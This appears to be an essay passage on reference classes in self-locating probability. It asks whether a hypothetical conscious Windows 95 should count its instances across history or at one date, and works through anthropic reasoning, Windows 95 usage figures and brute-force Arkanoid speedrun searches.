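# Reference classes in self-locating probability: counting a program's instances across history and counting those running now

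## The Windows 95 example and the terms it needs

A self-locating probability is the credence, or degree of belief, that someone gives to a claim about who they are, where they are or what time it is. Unlike "Norway has five million inhabitants", the claim "I am in Norway" is about the speaker's place in the world, and a lost traveller with a perfect map could still be unsure of it. People usually set their credence in such a claim by counting all the individuals who might, for all they know, be them, and taking the share for whom the claim is true. The group they count is called the reference class, and different reference classes can give very different credences.

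"Are we so good to simulate?", an essay by the researcher Katja Grace, questions the argument that humans probably live in a computer simulation. In a comment on the essay, a reader imagines that Windows 95, the operating system Microsoft released in 1995, is conscious and exists at a time when there are virtual machines. A virtual machine is, roughly, a program that behaves enough like a computer for an operating system to run inside it. The conscious Windows 95 knows about Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power. It reasons that computing resources will become so plentiful that virtual machines will run a great many copies of it, and it becomes convinced that it is inside one. The reader tentatively suggests that it would usually be wrong. Most copies of Windows 95 in history ran on ordinary PCs, and people have by now largely stopped running it in virtual machines.

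The reader offers no figures, and the claim about history is a guess, though a plausible one for a system that came with so many PCs in the 1990s. Even if it is true, the verdict that Windows 95 would usually be wrong doesn't follow, because the reader changes the reference class halfway through. The Windows 95 that does the reasoning exists when virtual machines exist, but the verdict is based on every copy that ever ran, including copies from before anyone could have put Windows 95 in a virtual machine. Those early copies would not have drawn the conclusion, so they cannot have been mistaken in drawing it. To find out how often the reasoning misleads, one would have to look only at the copies that use it, and most of those could be in virtual machines even if most copies in history were not.

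If only a few hundred copies of Windows 95 still run in virtual machines, but hardly anyone runs it directly on an old PC any more, a copy running today is still probably in a virtual machine. The probability depends on the share of running copies that are in virtual machines, and that share can rise even as the number of copies of each kind falls.

Should the program locate itself among all the copies that ever run, the copies running at the same time as it, or some other group?

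Taking this question seriously doesn't require a view on whether software can be conscious. We stipulate that Windows 95 is conscious so that the example has a subject that can wonder about its situation. A person who woke up without knowing where or when they were would raise the same problem. The stipulation must cover copies in virtual machines as well as copies on PCs. If only the copies on PCs were conscious, any copy that found itself wondering could conclude that it was on a PC without counting anything. The example also assumes that a copy cannot check which kind of machine it is on.

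### Copies and the machines they run on

Windows 95 is a type, meaning a kind of program that can have any number of running copies. Each running copy is an instance. Ten PCs running Windows 95 contain ten instances. An installation disc is not an instance because it is not a running copy. The distinction matters because the type has no location. "Is Windows 95 in a virtual machine?" has no answer, since some instances are and others are not. Self-locating questions therefore make sense only for a particular instance.

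An instance is native if it runs directly on the physical hardware its makers wrote it for, and emulated if it runs inside a virtual machine or an emulator. A virtual machine sends most of the program's instructions straight to the real processor, while an emulator imitates the processor and carries out each instruction in software. This difference doesn't matter for self-location, because in both cases the instance runs inside another program, so "emulated" can cover both.

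The resources needed for emulation matter because they affect when emulated instances can exist. Microsoft (2026) works through a hypothetical case from the early 1990s: running the MS-DOS version of the puzzle game Chip's Challenge in an emulator inside Windows 3.0. The target processor, the 80286, had no support for virtualization, so programmers would have had to write an instruction-level emulator and also imitate the keyboard controller, timer chip, interrupt controller, video card and hard drive. If Windows took an optimistic 256KB of the machine's 1MB of memory, the emulated system 512KB and the emulated video card 64KB, only 192KB would remain for the emulator. A computer just powerful enough to run a program has little room to emulate another computer running it. One would therefore expect native instances of most programs to come early and emulated ones to come later, on bigger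 machines, which is why it matters whether one counts over all of history or at a single date.

The history count is the share of all instances, past, present and future, that are in a given situation, such as being emulated. The date count is the same share among only the instances running at one date. The reader's Windows 95 runs at a particular date, but the conclusion about it comes from a history count.

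The example works only if "a time when virtual machines existed" means a time when there were virtual machines that could run Windows 95 itself, which is presumably how the reader understands it. Virtual machines of a sort were already on PCs when Windows 95 came out. Chappell's *Windows 3.1 in a Windows 95 Virtual Machine* describes how Windows 95 could run the graphical part of Windows 3.1 as a DOS program in a virtual machine, and adds that Windows 3.1 could do the same. Taken literally, the phrase therefore covers the whole life of Windows 95, so it would exclude no instances and the two classes would be identical.

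### The reference class problem in ordinary statistics

The reference class problem is much older than puzzles about simulated minds. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, trace it through John Venn in 1866 and Hans Reichenbach in 1949 to a modern treatment by Alan Hájek in 2007. Their example is a life insurer that wants the probability that Alice will die within the next twelve months. Alice will either die or not, and records of past deaths don't contain a probability specific to her. The insurer can instead find people who resemble her in age, sex, weight and medical history, and use the proportion who died within a year as her probability. No one matches Alice in every respect, so the insurer has to choose which characteristics to match. Alice belongs both to the group of people of her age and weight and to the group with her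 medical condition, and these groups may have different death rates.

Roth and Tolbert give a precise version of this. Let *F*(*e*) = 1 mean that individual *e* has the property of interest, and let *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ be groups large enough for a statistician to measure how common the property is in each. The statistician can estimate Pr[*F*(*e*) = 1 | *e* ∈ *S*ᵢ], the rate within a group, but not Pr[*F*(*e*) = 1 | *e*], the probability for the individual. The reference class problem arises for *e* when *e* belongs to two groups *S*ᵢ and *S*ⱼ, neither group contains the other, and their rates differ.

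A case from legal philosophy, in a version by Renée Bolinger, illustrates the reference class problem. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only ten of them pay. Ten of the attendees are boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred, who attended, is both a scout and a Canadian. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. Reichenbach's advice was to use the most specific class for which there are reliable data, but Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so the most specific class contains no one else to provide data.

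(The figures as they stand actually give Alfred away. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, there were only ten, and Alfred is the only person who could appear in both groups, so he must have paid. With twenty payers in the crowd the puzzle comes back, and the three rates are 98%, 10% and 33%.)

The Windows 95 case resembles Alfred's but differs in two ways. First, Alfred's two groups only overlap, whereas the instances running today all belong to the larger class of instances that ever run, so the two classes do not clash in the sense that Roth and Tolbert define. Second, Reichenbach's advice to use the narrower class gives a clear answer here, which is the date count. But an instance can follow that advice only if it knows the date.

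The other difference is that more facts about the world would remove the insurer's uncertainty but not necessarily the program's. An insurer has to rely on groups because its records are finite and don't cover Alice's own future. If it had a complete list of who dies and when, it could look her up. If the conscious Windows 95 had a complete list of every instance that ever runs, with the date and type of machine for each, it still could not look itself up, because it does not know which entry it is. Philosophers have proposed special rules for this kind of uncertainty because more facts may not resolve it.

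### Rules for locating oneself

The best-known rule is the Self-Sampling Assumption, or SSA, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). According to SSA, an observer should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. Bostrom's simplest illustration, in the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, is a world consisting of a dungeon with a hundred cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. All the prisoners know this, but none can see the outside of their own cell. Each should be 90% confident that their cell is blue.

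Reasoning "as if" one were picked at random does not require an actual random pick. Bostrom's prisoners may have been in their cells since birth, or since the beginning of the universe, and the answer would be the same as long as they had no other clue to the colour. An instance of Windows 95 can likewise treat itself as a random pick from a class of instances.

In a case this simple, a more modest rule, the indifference principle, gives the same result. Applied to self-location, it requires dividing credence equally among the positions one cannot tell apart from one's own. The prisoner has a hundred such positions, ninety of them blue, and so should have 90% credence in being in a blue one.

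All the prisoners in the dungeon exist at the same time, so the case has the form of a date count. Bostrom takes an example from the philosopher John Leslie in which the people do not all live at the same time. Three people each receive an emerald in one century, and five thousand others each receive one several centuries later. Someone who has an emerald and knows the plan, but not which century it is, should bet on the later one. Counting all the recipients equally gives a credence of 5,000/5,003, or about 99.9%, that it is the later century. This is a small history count, because the reference class includes people who never live at the same time. Counting them all seems reasonable here, but that depends on the person not knowing the century.

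Under a rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), the fact that one exists favours hypotheses on which more observers in one's position exist, in proportion to their number. In Bostrom's test case, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person in a dark room if it lands tails, or two people in separate dark rooms if it lands heads. Someone who wakes in one of these rooms and uses SSA without SIA should give tails a credence of 1/2. Someone who accepts SIA should give tails 1/3, since heads produces twice as many people who might be them. The two rules therefore give different answers when the number of observers is uncertain, as it would be for a program trying to guess how many copies of itself people will eventually run.

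SSA does not specify what belongs in "one's reference class". In a later chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom lists the boundary of the class among the questions that a satisfactory theory must still address. There he also switches from counting observers to counting observer-moments, which are brief stretches of one observer's existence. Under the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, one should treat one's present observer-moment as "a random sample from the set of all observer-moments in its reference class".

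Bostrom's example of Mr. Amnesiac shows why one might count observer-moments instead of observers. Mr. Amnesiac is the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and he forgets everything almost immediately. Posters in both rooms explain the set-up. He knows who he is and all the relevant facts about his world, but not which room he is in now. Counting observers doesn't help, since there is only one. Counting observer-moments gives him a credence of 2/3 for Room 1, because twice as many of his moments take place there. The length of a moment makes no difference, provided that all moments are equally long and short enough for the case.

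Even when counting observers gives an answer, counting observer-moments can give a different one. Suppose instead that two different people are in the rooms, one in Room 1 for two hours and one in Room 2 for one hour, both in the dark and unable to remember how long they have been there. Each person's credence for being in Room 1 is 1/2 if they count people and again 2/3 if they count observer-moments.

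Instances of Windows 95 vary far more than this in how long they run. One might run for months on an office PC, and another for ten minutes in an emulator. The two count equally as instances, but the one on the office PC contributes far more observer-moments. Bostrom thinks it may be appropriate to measure moments in subjective time, meaning the amount of thought and experience that takes place, so that a mind running on a faster computer would have more moments per second than the same mind on a slower one. He does not insist on this, and the rest of his discussion does not depend on it. If he is right, ten minutes in an emulator on a fast modern machine could contain more observer-moments than ten minutes on a PC from 1995.

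## Three ways to count the instances of a program

"Most copies of Windows 95 ran on ordinary PCs" can mean several things. Suppose an office PC ran Windows 95 for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for three years, and somebody ran it in a browser tab for ten minutes this morning. If every boot makes a new copy, the PC accounts for 750 copies and the tab for one. If we count running time instead, the PC counts 36,000 times as much as the tab. If we count only copies running today, the PC adds none, because its owner threw it out long ago.

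### Starts, running time and dates

Counting by starts treats each boot as one instance, which lasts until somebody shuts it down. Let *k* stand for the kind of instance, native or emulated. If *S*ₖ is the number of starts of kind *k* across history and *S* is the number of starts of both kinds, the share of kind *k* is

*s*ₖ = *S*ₖ / *S*

Counting starts requires a rule for what a start is, and emulators make such a rule awkward. Insignia Solutions sold SoftWindows 95, an emulator that ran PC programs on a Macintosh. According to the Centre for Computing History's *SoftWindows 95*, its TurboStart feature loaded Windows 95 instantly, so that users could carry on where they had left off. Presumably the emulator saved the state of the imitated PC to disk and read it back. One could count this as a single instance with gaps in it or as a new instance each time the state was loaded, and the number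 of starts depends on that choice.

Counting by running time avoids the problem. Let *n*ₖ(*t*) be the number of instances of kind *k* running at time *t*, and let *n*(*t*) be the number of both kinds. If three copies run for one hour and five run for the next, the total is eight instance-hours, however many times anyone restarted them. The integral ∫ *n*ₖ(*t*) d*t* is this sum taken over the whole of history, and the share of kind *k* is

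*h*ₖ = ∫ *n*ₖ(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *n*(*t*) d*t*

A convenient unit is the instance-year, which is one copy running continuously for a year, or 8,760 copies running for an hour each.

Both of these are history counts. The date count uses the same numbers *n*ₖ(*t*) but looks at only one moment:

*d*ₖ(*t*) = *n*ₖ(*t*) / *n*(*t*)

A program has one value of *h*ₖ, but it has a value of *d*ₖ for every date on which at least one copy runs.

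Counting by running time gives the same shares as counting observer-moments if every hour contains equally many moments. Measuring moments in subjective time instead requires multiplying each *n*ₖ(*t*) by the speed at which copies of that kind run, so an hour on a slow emulator counts for less than an hour on a PC.

### How the history share depends on the date shares

The history share is an average of the date shares. By the definition of the date share, *n*ₖ(*t*) = *d*ₖ(*t*) × *n*(*t*). Putting this into the formula for *h*ₖ gives

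*h*ₖ = ∫ *d*ₖ(*t*) *n*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *n*(*t*) d*t*

The denominator is the total running time of every copy there ever is. Dividing *n*(*t*) by it gives a weight *w*(*t*), and these weights add up to one over the whole of history, so

*h*ₖ = ∫ *d*ₖ(*t*) *w*(*t*) d*t*

Each date therefore contributes its own share, and its weight is the number of instances running at that date. A year in which fifty million copies run counts fifty million times as much as a year in which one copy does. (Starts obey the same relation: the share across history is the average of the daily shares, with the number of starts on each day as its weight.)

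If the mix of native and emulated copies never changes, every date share is the same and the history share must equal it, however much the total number running rises or falls. If the mix does change, the history share must still lie between the lowest and highest date shares. For example, if at least 10% of the copies running at every date are emulated, the history share can't be 5%.

The two counts can nevertheless have different majorities. This happens when one kind of instance dominates at the dates when many copies run and the other dominates at the dates when few do. For example, most copies in history may be native while most copies running at some later dates are emulated. The history count has a native majority if the sum of *n*ₙ(*t*) − *n*ₑ(*t*) over all dates is positive, where the subscripts n and e stand for native and emulated. Even if nearly all copies at the late dates are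 emulated, their lead of a few thousand does little to offset an earlier native lead of many millions.

The conscious Windows 95 overlooks actual usage when it reasons from Moore's law. Growth in computing power raises the number of copies that people could run, but the weights depend on the number they do run. For an old operating system, that number can fall sharply even while computers get a thousand times faster.

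### An invented example

The following numbers are made up, not estimates for Windows 95. The program has an early period, when nearly everyone runs it on the hardware it was written for, and a late period, when a few enthusiasts run it, mostly in emulators. Running time is in millions of instance-years. The last column assumes that native sessions last 5 hours and emulated sessions last half an hour.

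| | Native | Emulated | Emulated share, by running time | Emulated share, by starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early period | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Late period | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% | 98.9% |
| All of history | 500.1 | 1.9 | 0.38% | 3.7% |

If the mix stays constant within each period, the first two rows give the date shares. An instance that knows it is running in the late period and counts only its contemporaries should be 90% confident that it is emulated. An instance that counts every instance that ever runs should be less than 0.5% confident that it is emulated. Emulated use falls slightly, from 1 in the early period to 0.9 in the late one, and its share rises from 0.2% to 90% only because native use almost disappears.

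The history share is an average of the shares in the two periods, weighted by instance-years. The early period contains 501 of the 502 million instance-years, so its weight is 99.8%, and the late period's is 0.2%. The early period contributes 0.998 × 0.2%, or about 0.2%, and the late period contributes 0.002 × 90%, or about 0.18%, so the history share is about 0.38%. It is this small even though nearly half of all emulated running time falls in the late period.

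If both kinds of use in the late period were a hundred times as high, with 10 native and 90 emulated instances, the history share would rise to 15%. At a thousand times, it would be 60%. The late date share would stay at 90% in both cases. Emulated instances become the majority across history when late use is about 624 times the table's figure, because the emulated lead of 0.8 in the late period, multiplied by 624, cancels the native lead of 499 in the early period. If the late period in the table represents twenty years, enthusiasts would have to keep running the program at the same rate for about 12,500 years to reach that point.

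### Short sessions and long ones

The last column of the table differs from the one beside it because emulated sessions are shorter. The total running time of a kind of instance is the number of starts multiplied by the average length of a session. Writing *R*ₖ for the running time and *L*ₖ for the average length, *R*ₖ = *S*ₖ × *L*ₖ, and so

*S*ₑ / *S*ₙ = (*R*ₑ / *R*ₙ) × (*L*ₙ / *L*ₑ)

When native sessions last ten times as long as emulated ones, counting starts instead of running time multiplies the odds of being emulated by ten. Across history, the odds rise from 1.9:500.1 to 19:500.1, which makes the emulated share 3.7%. In the late period, they rise from 9:1 to 90:1, which makes it 98.9%. The two counts agree when native and emulated sessions have the same average length.

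The same effect occurs in queues. In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg imagines someone who repeatedly picks one of two queues at random, where one takes a time *T* and the other 2*T*. Half of the visits are to the slow queue, but the person spends 2*T* / (*T* + 2*T*), or two thirds, of their waiting time there. A random minute of waiting is therefore twice as likely to be in the slow queue as in the fast one. Sandberg offers this as part of the reason why one's own queue always seems slower, along with people's tendency to forget short waits. He also mentions Bostrom's version about traffic, in which a driver should treat the present observation as a random one from all drivers' observations. Drivers in the slow lane make more of these observations because they take longer to cover the same stretch of road.

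Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. The chance that a random moment falls within a particular session is proportional to the length of that session, so a sample of moments contains too many long sessions, if sessions are what one wanted to sample. The size of the bias has a simple formula. If sessions have an average length μ and a variance σ², the average length of the session in progress at a random moment is

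μ + σ² / μ

For the two queues, μ is 1.5*T* and σ² is 0.25*T*², which gives about 1.67*T*. Sandberg derives the same expression for the friendship paradox, in which your friends have, on average, more friends than you do. People with many friends appear on many other people's lists of friends, much as a long session covers many moments.

In the late period of the invented example, the average session lasts 33 minutes. The average session in progress at a random moment lasts 57 minutes, because the few native sessions last five hours each and are much more likely to be running at that moment. Someone who looked at a log of every boot would correctly find that 98.9% were emulated, and someone who checked every machine at noon would correctly find that 90% of the running sessions were.

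The two figures can be read as success rates for guesses made at different times. Suppose every instance in the example guesses "I am native" once, as it starts. Across history, 96.3% of these guesses are right. If every instance instead guesses once an hour for as long as it runs, 99.6% are right. A subject that wonders about its situation only at start-up would seem to have reason to count starts, and one that is equally likely to wonder at any moment would seem to have reason to count running time. A subject that wonders only while idle would need a count of idle time, which the table does not include.

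In this example, counting starts instead of running time doesn't change which kind is in the majority, but with different session lengths it could. Native running time across history is about 263 times emulated running time, so emulated starts would outnumber native ones if native sessions were more than 263 times as long as emulated ones. If emulated sessions lasted half an hour, native sessions would have to last more than five and a half days. People leave some computers running that long, but probably didn't do so with most PCs in the 1990s.

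### How many people ran Windows 95 on a PC

The reader who invented the conscious Windows 95 example claimed that most instances in history did not run in a virtual machine, and that people no longer bother to run it in one. Sales figures give an idea of the scale of use outside virtual machines, though they count units shipped, not starts or running time.

Windows 95 went on sale on 24 August 1995. Microsoft's *One-Year Anniversary of Windows 95 to Be Celebrated* (1996) reports worldwide shipments of 40 million units in the first year. It also cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that the number of copies in use would reach 70 million in 1996 and 132 million in 1997. The IDC figures are predictions, not measurements, and they appear in a press release celebrating the product. The Computer History Museum's *Microsoft Windows 95 launch, New York City* states that within two years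 Windows 95 was on more computers than any other operating system.

Windows 95 continued to sell after its successor, Windows 98, came out. *Win95 lives* (The Register, 1999) reports IDC's estimate that 51 million units of Windows 95 shipped in 1998, or 57.4% of a market of 89 million. The estimate for Windows 98, which was on sale for only the last five months of the year, was 15 million. *Windows 95 remains most popular operating system* (Miles and Wilcox, 1999) reports the same survey, so it isn't independent evidence, but it adds some detail on who was buying. In January 1999 Microsoft sold large customers 81,002 copies of Windows 95 separately from new PCs, and 9,897 of Windows 98. By May the gap had narrowed to 21,313 against 14,432. Company desktops and laptops still mostly ran Windows 95, partly because firms didn't want to change anything just before the year 2000.

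Microsoft ended mainstream support for Windows 95 at the end of 2000 and extended support a year later, but people kept running it. eWEEK's *A Decade Later* (2005) describes support forums that still had plenty of Windows 95 users ten years after its release, some of them struggling to keep ageing computers working.

Microsoft's 40 million units up to August 1996 and IDC's 51 million for 1998 add up to 91 million. This leaves out the sixteen months in between and everything after 1998, so the real total must be well above 91 million. But not every unit shipped is a copy in use, since a company might buy a PC with Windows 95 on it and immediately install something else.

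### How many people ran it in an emulator

Insignia Solutions' *SoftWindows 95 Administrator's Guide* (1996) shows that an emulator could run copies of Windows 95 within about a year of the system's launch. In June 1997 TidBITS, a newsletter for Macintosh users, reported that Connectix was about to ship Virtual PC, which emulated a Pentium processor on a Mac and came with Windows 95.

These products were for people who owned another kind of computer but needed a PC program, and they were slow. A reviewer for Salon (1998) installed a Windows organiser program in Virtual PC and found a delay between each keypress and the letter appearing, so that it "felt like typing through sludge". People presumably didn't use these products all day if they could avoid it.

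IDC's figures for 1998, as Miles and Wilcox give them, put a rough upper limit on the share of Windows 95 copies that were emulated. Mac OS had 5% of the market and Unix 0.8%, against 57.4% for Windows 95. If all those Macs and Unix machines had run an emulated Windows 95 for as many hours as a PC ran a native one, about 9% of the copies would have been emulated. The figures cover one year's shipments rather than all machines in use, and a few people may have run other emulators on PCs. But hardly any Mac owners can have run an emulator all day, so the real share must have been far lower.

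Emulating a PC on another PC made less sense, and running a virtual machine on one was technically hard. Smith (2026), in *Splitting Machines*, traces the difficulty to a condition that Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg published in 1974. The program that supervises a virtual machine must take control whenever the system inside it issues a sensitive instruction, one that reveals or changes the state of the whole machine. Every sensitive instruction must therefore also be privileged, meaning that the processor stops and hands over control when an ordinary program issues it. The Intel processors in PCs violated this condition in more than a dozen ways.

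VMware found a way round it. *Bringing Virtualization to the x86 Architecture with the Original VMware Workstation* (Bugnion, Devine and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that ran some code directly and translated the rest as it went along, at close to hardware speed. Smith dates the product to early 1999. It soon supported Windows 95, which is listed among the systems users could install in VMware 2.0 for Linux.

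VMware's sales were small next to those of Windows. Smith reports that the company was making $5 million "in a matter of months". Even at $50 a copy, which is probably too low, that would be only 100,000 customers, and many of them probably wanted to run something other than Windows 95. In Virtually Fun's *Today is 30 years since the launch of Windows 95*, a blogger who used an early version remembers being one of "those few of us" who took up virtual machines on PCs before businesses did.

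A fair assessment of the conscious program's reasoning must leave out the copies that ran before anyone could emulate it, but this removes very little. Emulators that could run Windows 95 existed from 1996, when native use was still growing quickly, and VMware arrived while large companies were still buying Windows 95 for their PCs. Most of the running time after either date was almost certainly native. Emulated copies would be the majority only if the count started much later, after most of the old PCs had gone.

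The reader's other claim, that people no longer bother to run Windows 95, is too strong. VMware's *Windows 95*, whose copyright date runs to 2014, still explains how to install the system. PCjs Machines' *Microsoft Windows 95* runs it inside a web page. For the thirtieth anniversary in August 2025, the blogger at Virtually Fun used an emulator to run a version that fits on two floppy disks. These pages show that there are still emulated copies, but not how many people run them or for how long.

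### What it would take to overturn the claim

Nobody seems to have measured most of the quantities that the three counts need. There are figures for units of Windows 95 shipped, but apparently none for how many hours a day people ran it or how often they restarted it. There is no public total of emulated sessions in any year, and no count of the old PCs that still run Windows 95, since a forgotten machine in a workshop does not appear in any statistics. So the history share can only be guessed at. The date share for 2026 is also unknown, but it could easily be above half, given how few PCs from the 1990s still work.

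One can still ask how much emulated use would be needed. Suppose that each of the 91 million units ran on a PC for two hours a day over three years, with one start a day. That makes about 200 billion hours, or 23 million instance-years, and 100 billion starts. (The invented example had 500 million instance-years of native use, which would be far too many on these assumptions.)

To match the 200 billion hours in half-hour sessions, people would have had to start about 36 million emulated copies of Windows 95 every day for thirty years, which would keep about 760,000 copies running at any given moment. Matching the number of native starts would take about nine million emulated starts a day. If the assumptions overstate native use tenfold, these daily figures drop to 3.6 million and 900,000, still far more than one would expect from a few slow Mac programs in the 1990s and a hobby since then.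 The reader's claim about history is therefore very probably true so far, by starts as well as by running time.

But a history count also includes future instances, which could change the result. At the 64MB that VMware recommends, 23 million copies of Windows 95 need about 1.5 million gigabytes of memory, or roughly 1,500 servers with a terabyte each. Ignoring processor load, a company that ran such a cluster for one year would produce as much emulated running time as all the native use in the estimate. A company probably has no reason to do this, even if it would be cheap.

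Emulated copies could outnumber the originals in starts with even less computing. About 32,000 emulated copies that each restarted every ten seconds would pass 100 billion starts within a year. If somebody did this in 2030, the date count for 1997 would not change, but most starts of Windows 95 in history would be emulated. An instance on an office PC in 1997 that knew about the plan and counted starts across all of history would then have to conclude that it was probably in an emulator.

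## Old games and other programs that are run again and again

Nobody has an obvious reason to run Windows 95 on thousands of servers, but hobbyists have done something similar with an old game. In an online discussion of the simulation argument, one participant claimed that nobody sane would waste computing power on vast numbers of simulations. A commenter answered with the example of Arkanoid, a Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at rows of blocks. Someone had run six processor cores for a year to search for nearly optimal play. The commenter strongly suspected that this one project had simulated more minutes of NES Arkanoid than people had ever played. If so, a history count for Arkanoid would give the opposite result from the one for Windows 95.

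### The Arkanoid searches

The search was for a tool-assisted speedrun, a list of button presses prepared with software to finish a game as fast as possible. Trying "every possible input", as Boing Boing (2019) described the search, would have been hopeless because a ten-second level has 600 frames and the controller's eight buttons allow 256 combinations in each. On TASVideos, a site that collects such runs, a player called Chef Stef explains that the search moved between the moments when the player's choices matter. These come only once or twice a second, for example when the ball reaches the paddle or an enemy is about to appear. This leaves about 10¹⁵ possibilities for a ten-second level, and the search could also drop any branch that lost a ball or fell behind the best known time.

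Chef Stef began with a script that controlled an NES emulator. The script tested thousands of paths an hour, but the search needed billions. So Chef Stef reverse-engineered the game and rewrote the rules for the ball, paddle, blocks and enemies in C++, without graphics or sound. To check the rewrite, Chef Stef fed an older speedrun into it and fixed every difference from the emulator until the whole run played back correctly. The rewrite ran for a year on six cores.

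The search therefore involved hardly any running copies of the program on the original cartridge. If each path covers half a second of play, a year in the emulator at 5,000 paths an hour would have produced about 6,000 hours of Arkanoid, as much as 600 people playing for ten hours each. A year of the rewrite at a billion paths an hour would have produced about 1.2 billion hours, as much as a million people playing for 1,200 hours each. Chef Stef doesn't give the rewrite's speed, but if it was anywhere near a billion paths an hour, the commenter is right as long as the rewrite counts as Arkanoid. If only copies of the original program count, this search adds almost no instances.

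In another TASVideos submission, a player called eien86 describes a later search, in which a program connected directly to an NES emulator ran for a month on 64 cores. The program took 2,529,914,332,046 steps, each time loading a saved state, changing the input and moving the game forward. If each step moved the game forward by one frame, or a sixtieth of a second, the total is about 11.7 million hours of play, or more than 1,300 years.

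Each core would have had to emulate a frame in about 66 microseconds, some 250 times as fast as the console. When eien86 returned to the game in 2025, the new write-up gave the old emulation time as "several milliseconds". If that means three milliseconds for each step, 64 cores could have completed only about 55 billion steps in a month, or 260,000 hours of play. The exact count is 45 times as high, but it is probably more reliable than a passing remark, especially as eien86 offered to let people check the logs.

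Sales figures for the NES version are hard to find, and nobody recorded how long its owners played it, so it isn't clear whether this search exceeded all human play. A million people would roughly match the higher estimate for the search by playing for twelve hours each, and the lower one by playing for about a quarter of an hour each. The 2025 search examined 1.5 million states a second, which is about 600,000 hours of play a day if each state is one frame, but it used a cut-down version of Chef Stef's rewrite instead of an NES emulator.

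Human play isn't quite the same as native running time either, since many people now play old console games in emulators. Their hours count as human play in the commenter's comparison but as emulated running time in a count across history. Emulated copies could therefore be the majority even if people have played more Arkanoid than any search has.

Counting starts gives a clearer answer. If loading a saved state counts as starting a new instance, eien86's month-long search contains 2.5 trillion starts. A million owners who each switched the game on a thousand times would produce one billion, so emulated starts would outnumber theirs by about 2,500 to one. No plausible sales figure would reverse that. But most of these emulated instances would last for only a frame or so, which is too short for a conscious Arkanoid to wonder about anything. One that ran for longer would remember playing from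 the beginning, even though somebody had loaded it a moment ago, because its saved state would include the whole game up to that point.

### Mario and machine learning

The commenter added that even if the claim about Arkanoid was wrong, software had surely played Mario on the NES orders of magnitude more than people had, because many beginners' machine-learning projects play years or centuries of it.

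Hackaday's *Neural Networks and Mario* (2015) describes MarI/O, a project of this kind by the programmer SethBling. MarI/O starts with a few random neural networks, runs each one on a level, and scores it on how far Mario gets. It then combines the best networks to make the next generation. After 34 generations, a network with fewer than a dozen neurons could finish the level without dying.

Hackaday gives no playing time, but a rough guess doesn't come close to centuries. With 300 networks in each generation and half a minute for each attempt, 34 generations would take 85 hours of play. To reach even one year, each generation would need about 31,000 attempts. (The level, Donut Plains 1, is also from Super Mario World, a game for Nintendo's next console, so these hours wouldn't count towards Mario on the NES at all.)

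Larger training runs contain more play. A run of 200 million frames, at 60 frames a second, is about 39 days of play. But Mario was also much more popular than most games. If ten million people had played the NES game for ten hours each, it would take about 108,000 runs of that size to match their total, and over a million to exceed it tenfold. About nine brute-force searches as big as eien86's would produce the same 100 million hours. The commenter could be right about Mario, but the hobby projects seem unlikely to be the reason.

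These are all figures for running time, and they don't show that a copy of Mario in a training run has experiences.

### MS-DOS and the fun games

A follow-up to the original Windows 95 comment suggests that our situation may be even worse. We may be like MS-DOS, the text-based operating system that came before Windows 95, which people emulate only for the fun games.

People who play old DOS games today often use DOSBox, an emulator that normally provides its own imitation of DOS. The game is then a copy of the original program running on a substitute operating system. If MS-DOS were conscious, it could therefore be wrong to expect the popularity of its games to produce many more copies of itself.

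MS-DOS did run in virtual machines in large numbers. Raymond Chen explains in a comment below his Microsoft article on Chip's Challenge that Windows 3.0 used virtual machines to run several MS-DOS sessions at once on PCs with an 80386 processor or better. Windows 3.0 came out in 1990, when MS-DOS was still in everyday use. Someone who opened a DOS spreadsheet alongside a Windows program on such a PC was running MS-DOS in a virtual machine. DOSBox didn't exist until 2000, and Chen notes that it needs a 200 MHz Pentium Pro to emulate even a 6 MHz 80286.

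Emulated copies could therefore make up a substantial share of MS-DOS instances before native copies had nearly disappeared. This did not require any interest in old software, because a newer system was using virtual machines to keep existing programs working.

### Which programs people run again

Chef Stef looked for a game that a brute-force search could finish in less than "multiple lifetimes", and picked Arkanoid because it offers so few meaningful choices. In a Mario game the player can start, stop or keep running on every frame, so skipping from decision to decision saves very little search time.

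Competition then gave people a reason to search again, since a record that somebody might still beat can justify a month of computing and a finished spreadsheet can't. Chef Stef's search cut the best time from 12 minutes 27 seconds to about 11:12. Eien86 reached 10:56 and then, working with Chef Stef's code, 10:21.

Old games also make convenient test beds. *Tetris Quest* describes how Antithesis, a software testing company, plays the NES version of Tetris by running many short trials of random inputs from known starting states. The company keeps the states that look interesting and runs more trials from those. This works well because the same inputs always produce the same result on an NES. Another game with the same property might have worked just as well.

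A mind that knows which program it is can learn little from other programs' histories about how often people run it. A Windows 95 that knows it is Windows 95 gets the same history share whether people run Arkanoid a thousand or a trillion times. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas, 2022) makes a related claim about people, rejecting the common view that if we found many simulations running, or ran them ourselves, we would have to think it more likely that we are in one.

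These cases are more useful to a mind that doesn't know which program it is, but they don't all support the same conclusion. If the mind takes little compute to run, it has some reason to expect many copies. But Arkanoid took little compute to search because it had simple rules and rare decisions, and a program that can wonder about its place in history presumably has neither. Chef Stef also removed everything that didn't affect the result, to gain speed. If a program's consciousness depended on a part removed this way, the stripped-down copies would not contain anyone who could wonder about being one of them.

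The examples are also a biased sample. Arkanoid came up in the discussion because somebody had run an enormous search on it. Nobody has run such a search on most programs from the 1980s, so they don't come up. A mind that took Arkanoid as typical would overestimate how often people re-run old programs, although a few heavily used programs could account for most of the emulated running time.

### Not knowing one's own type

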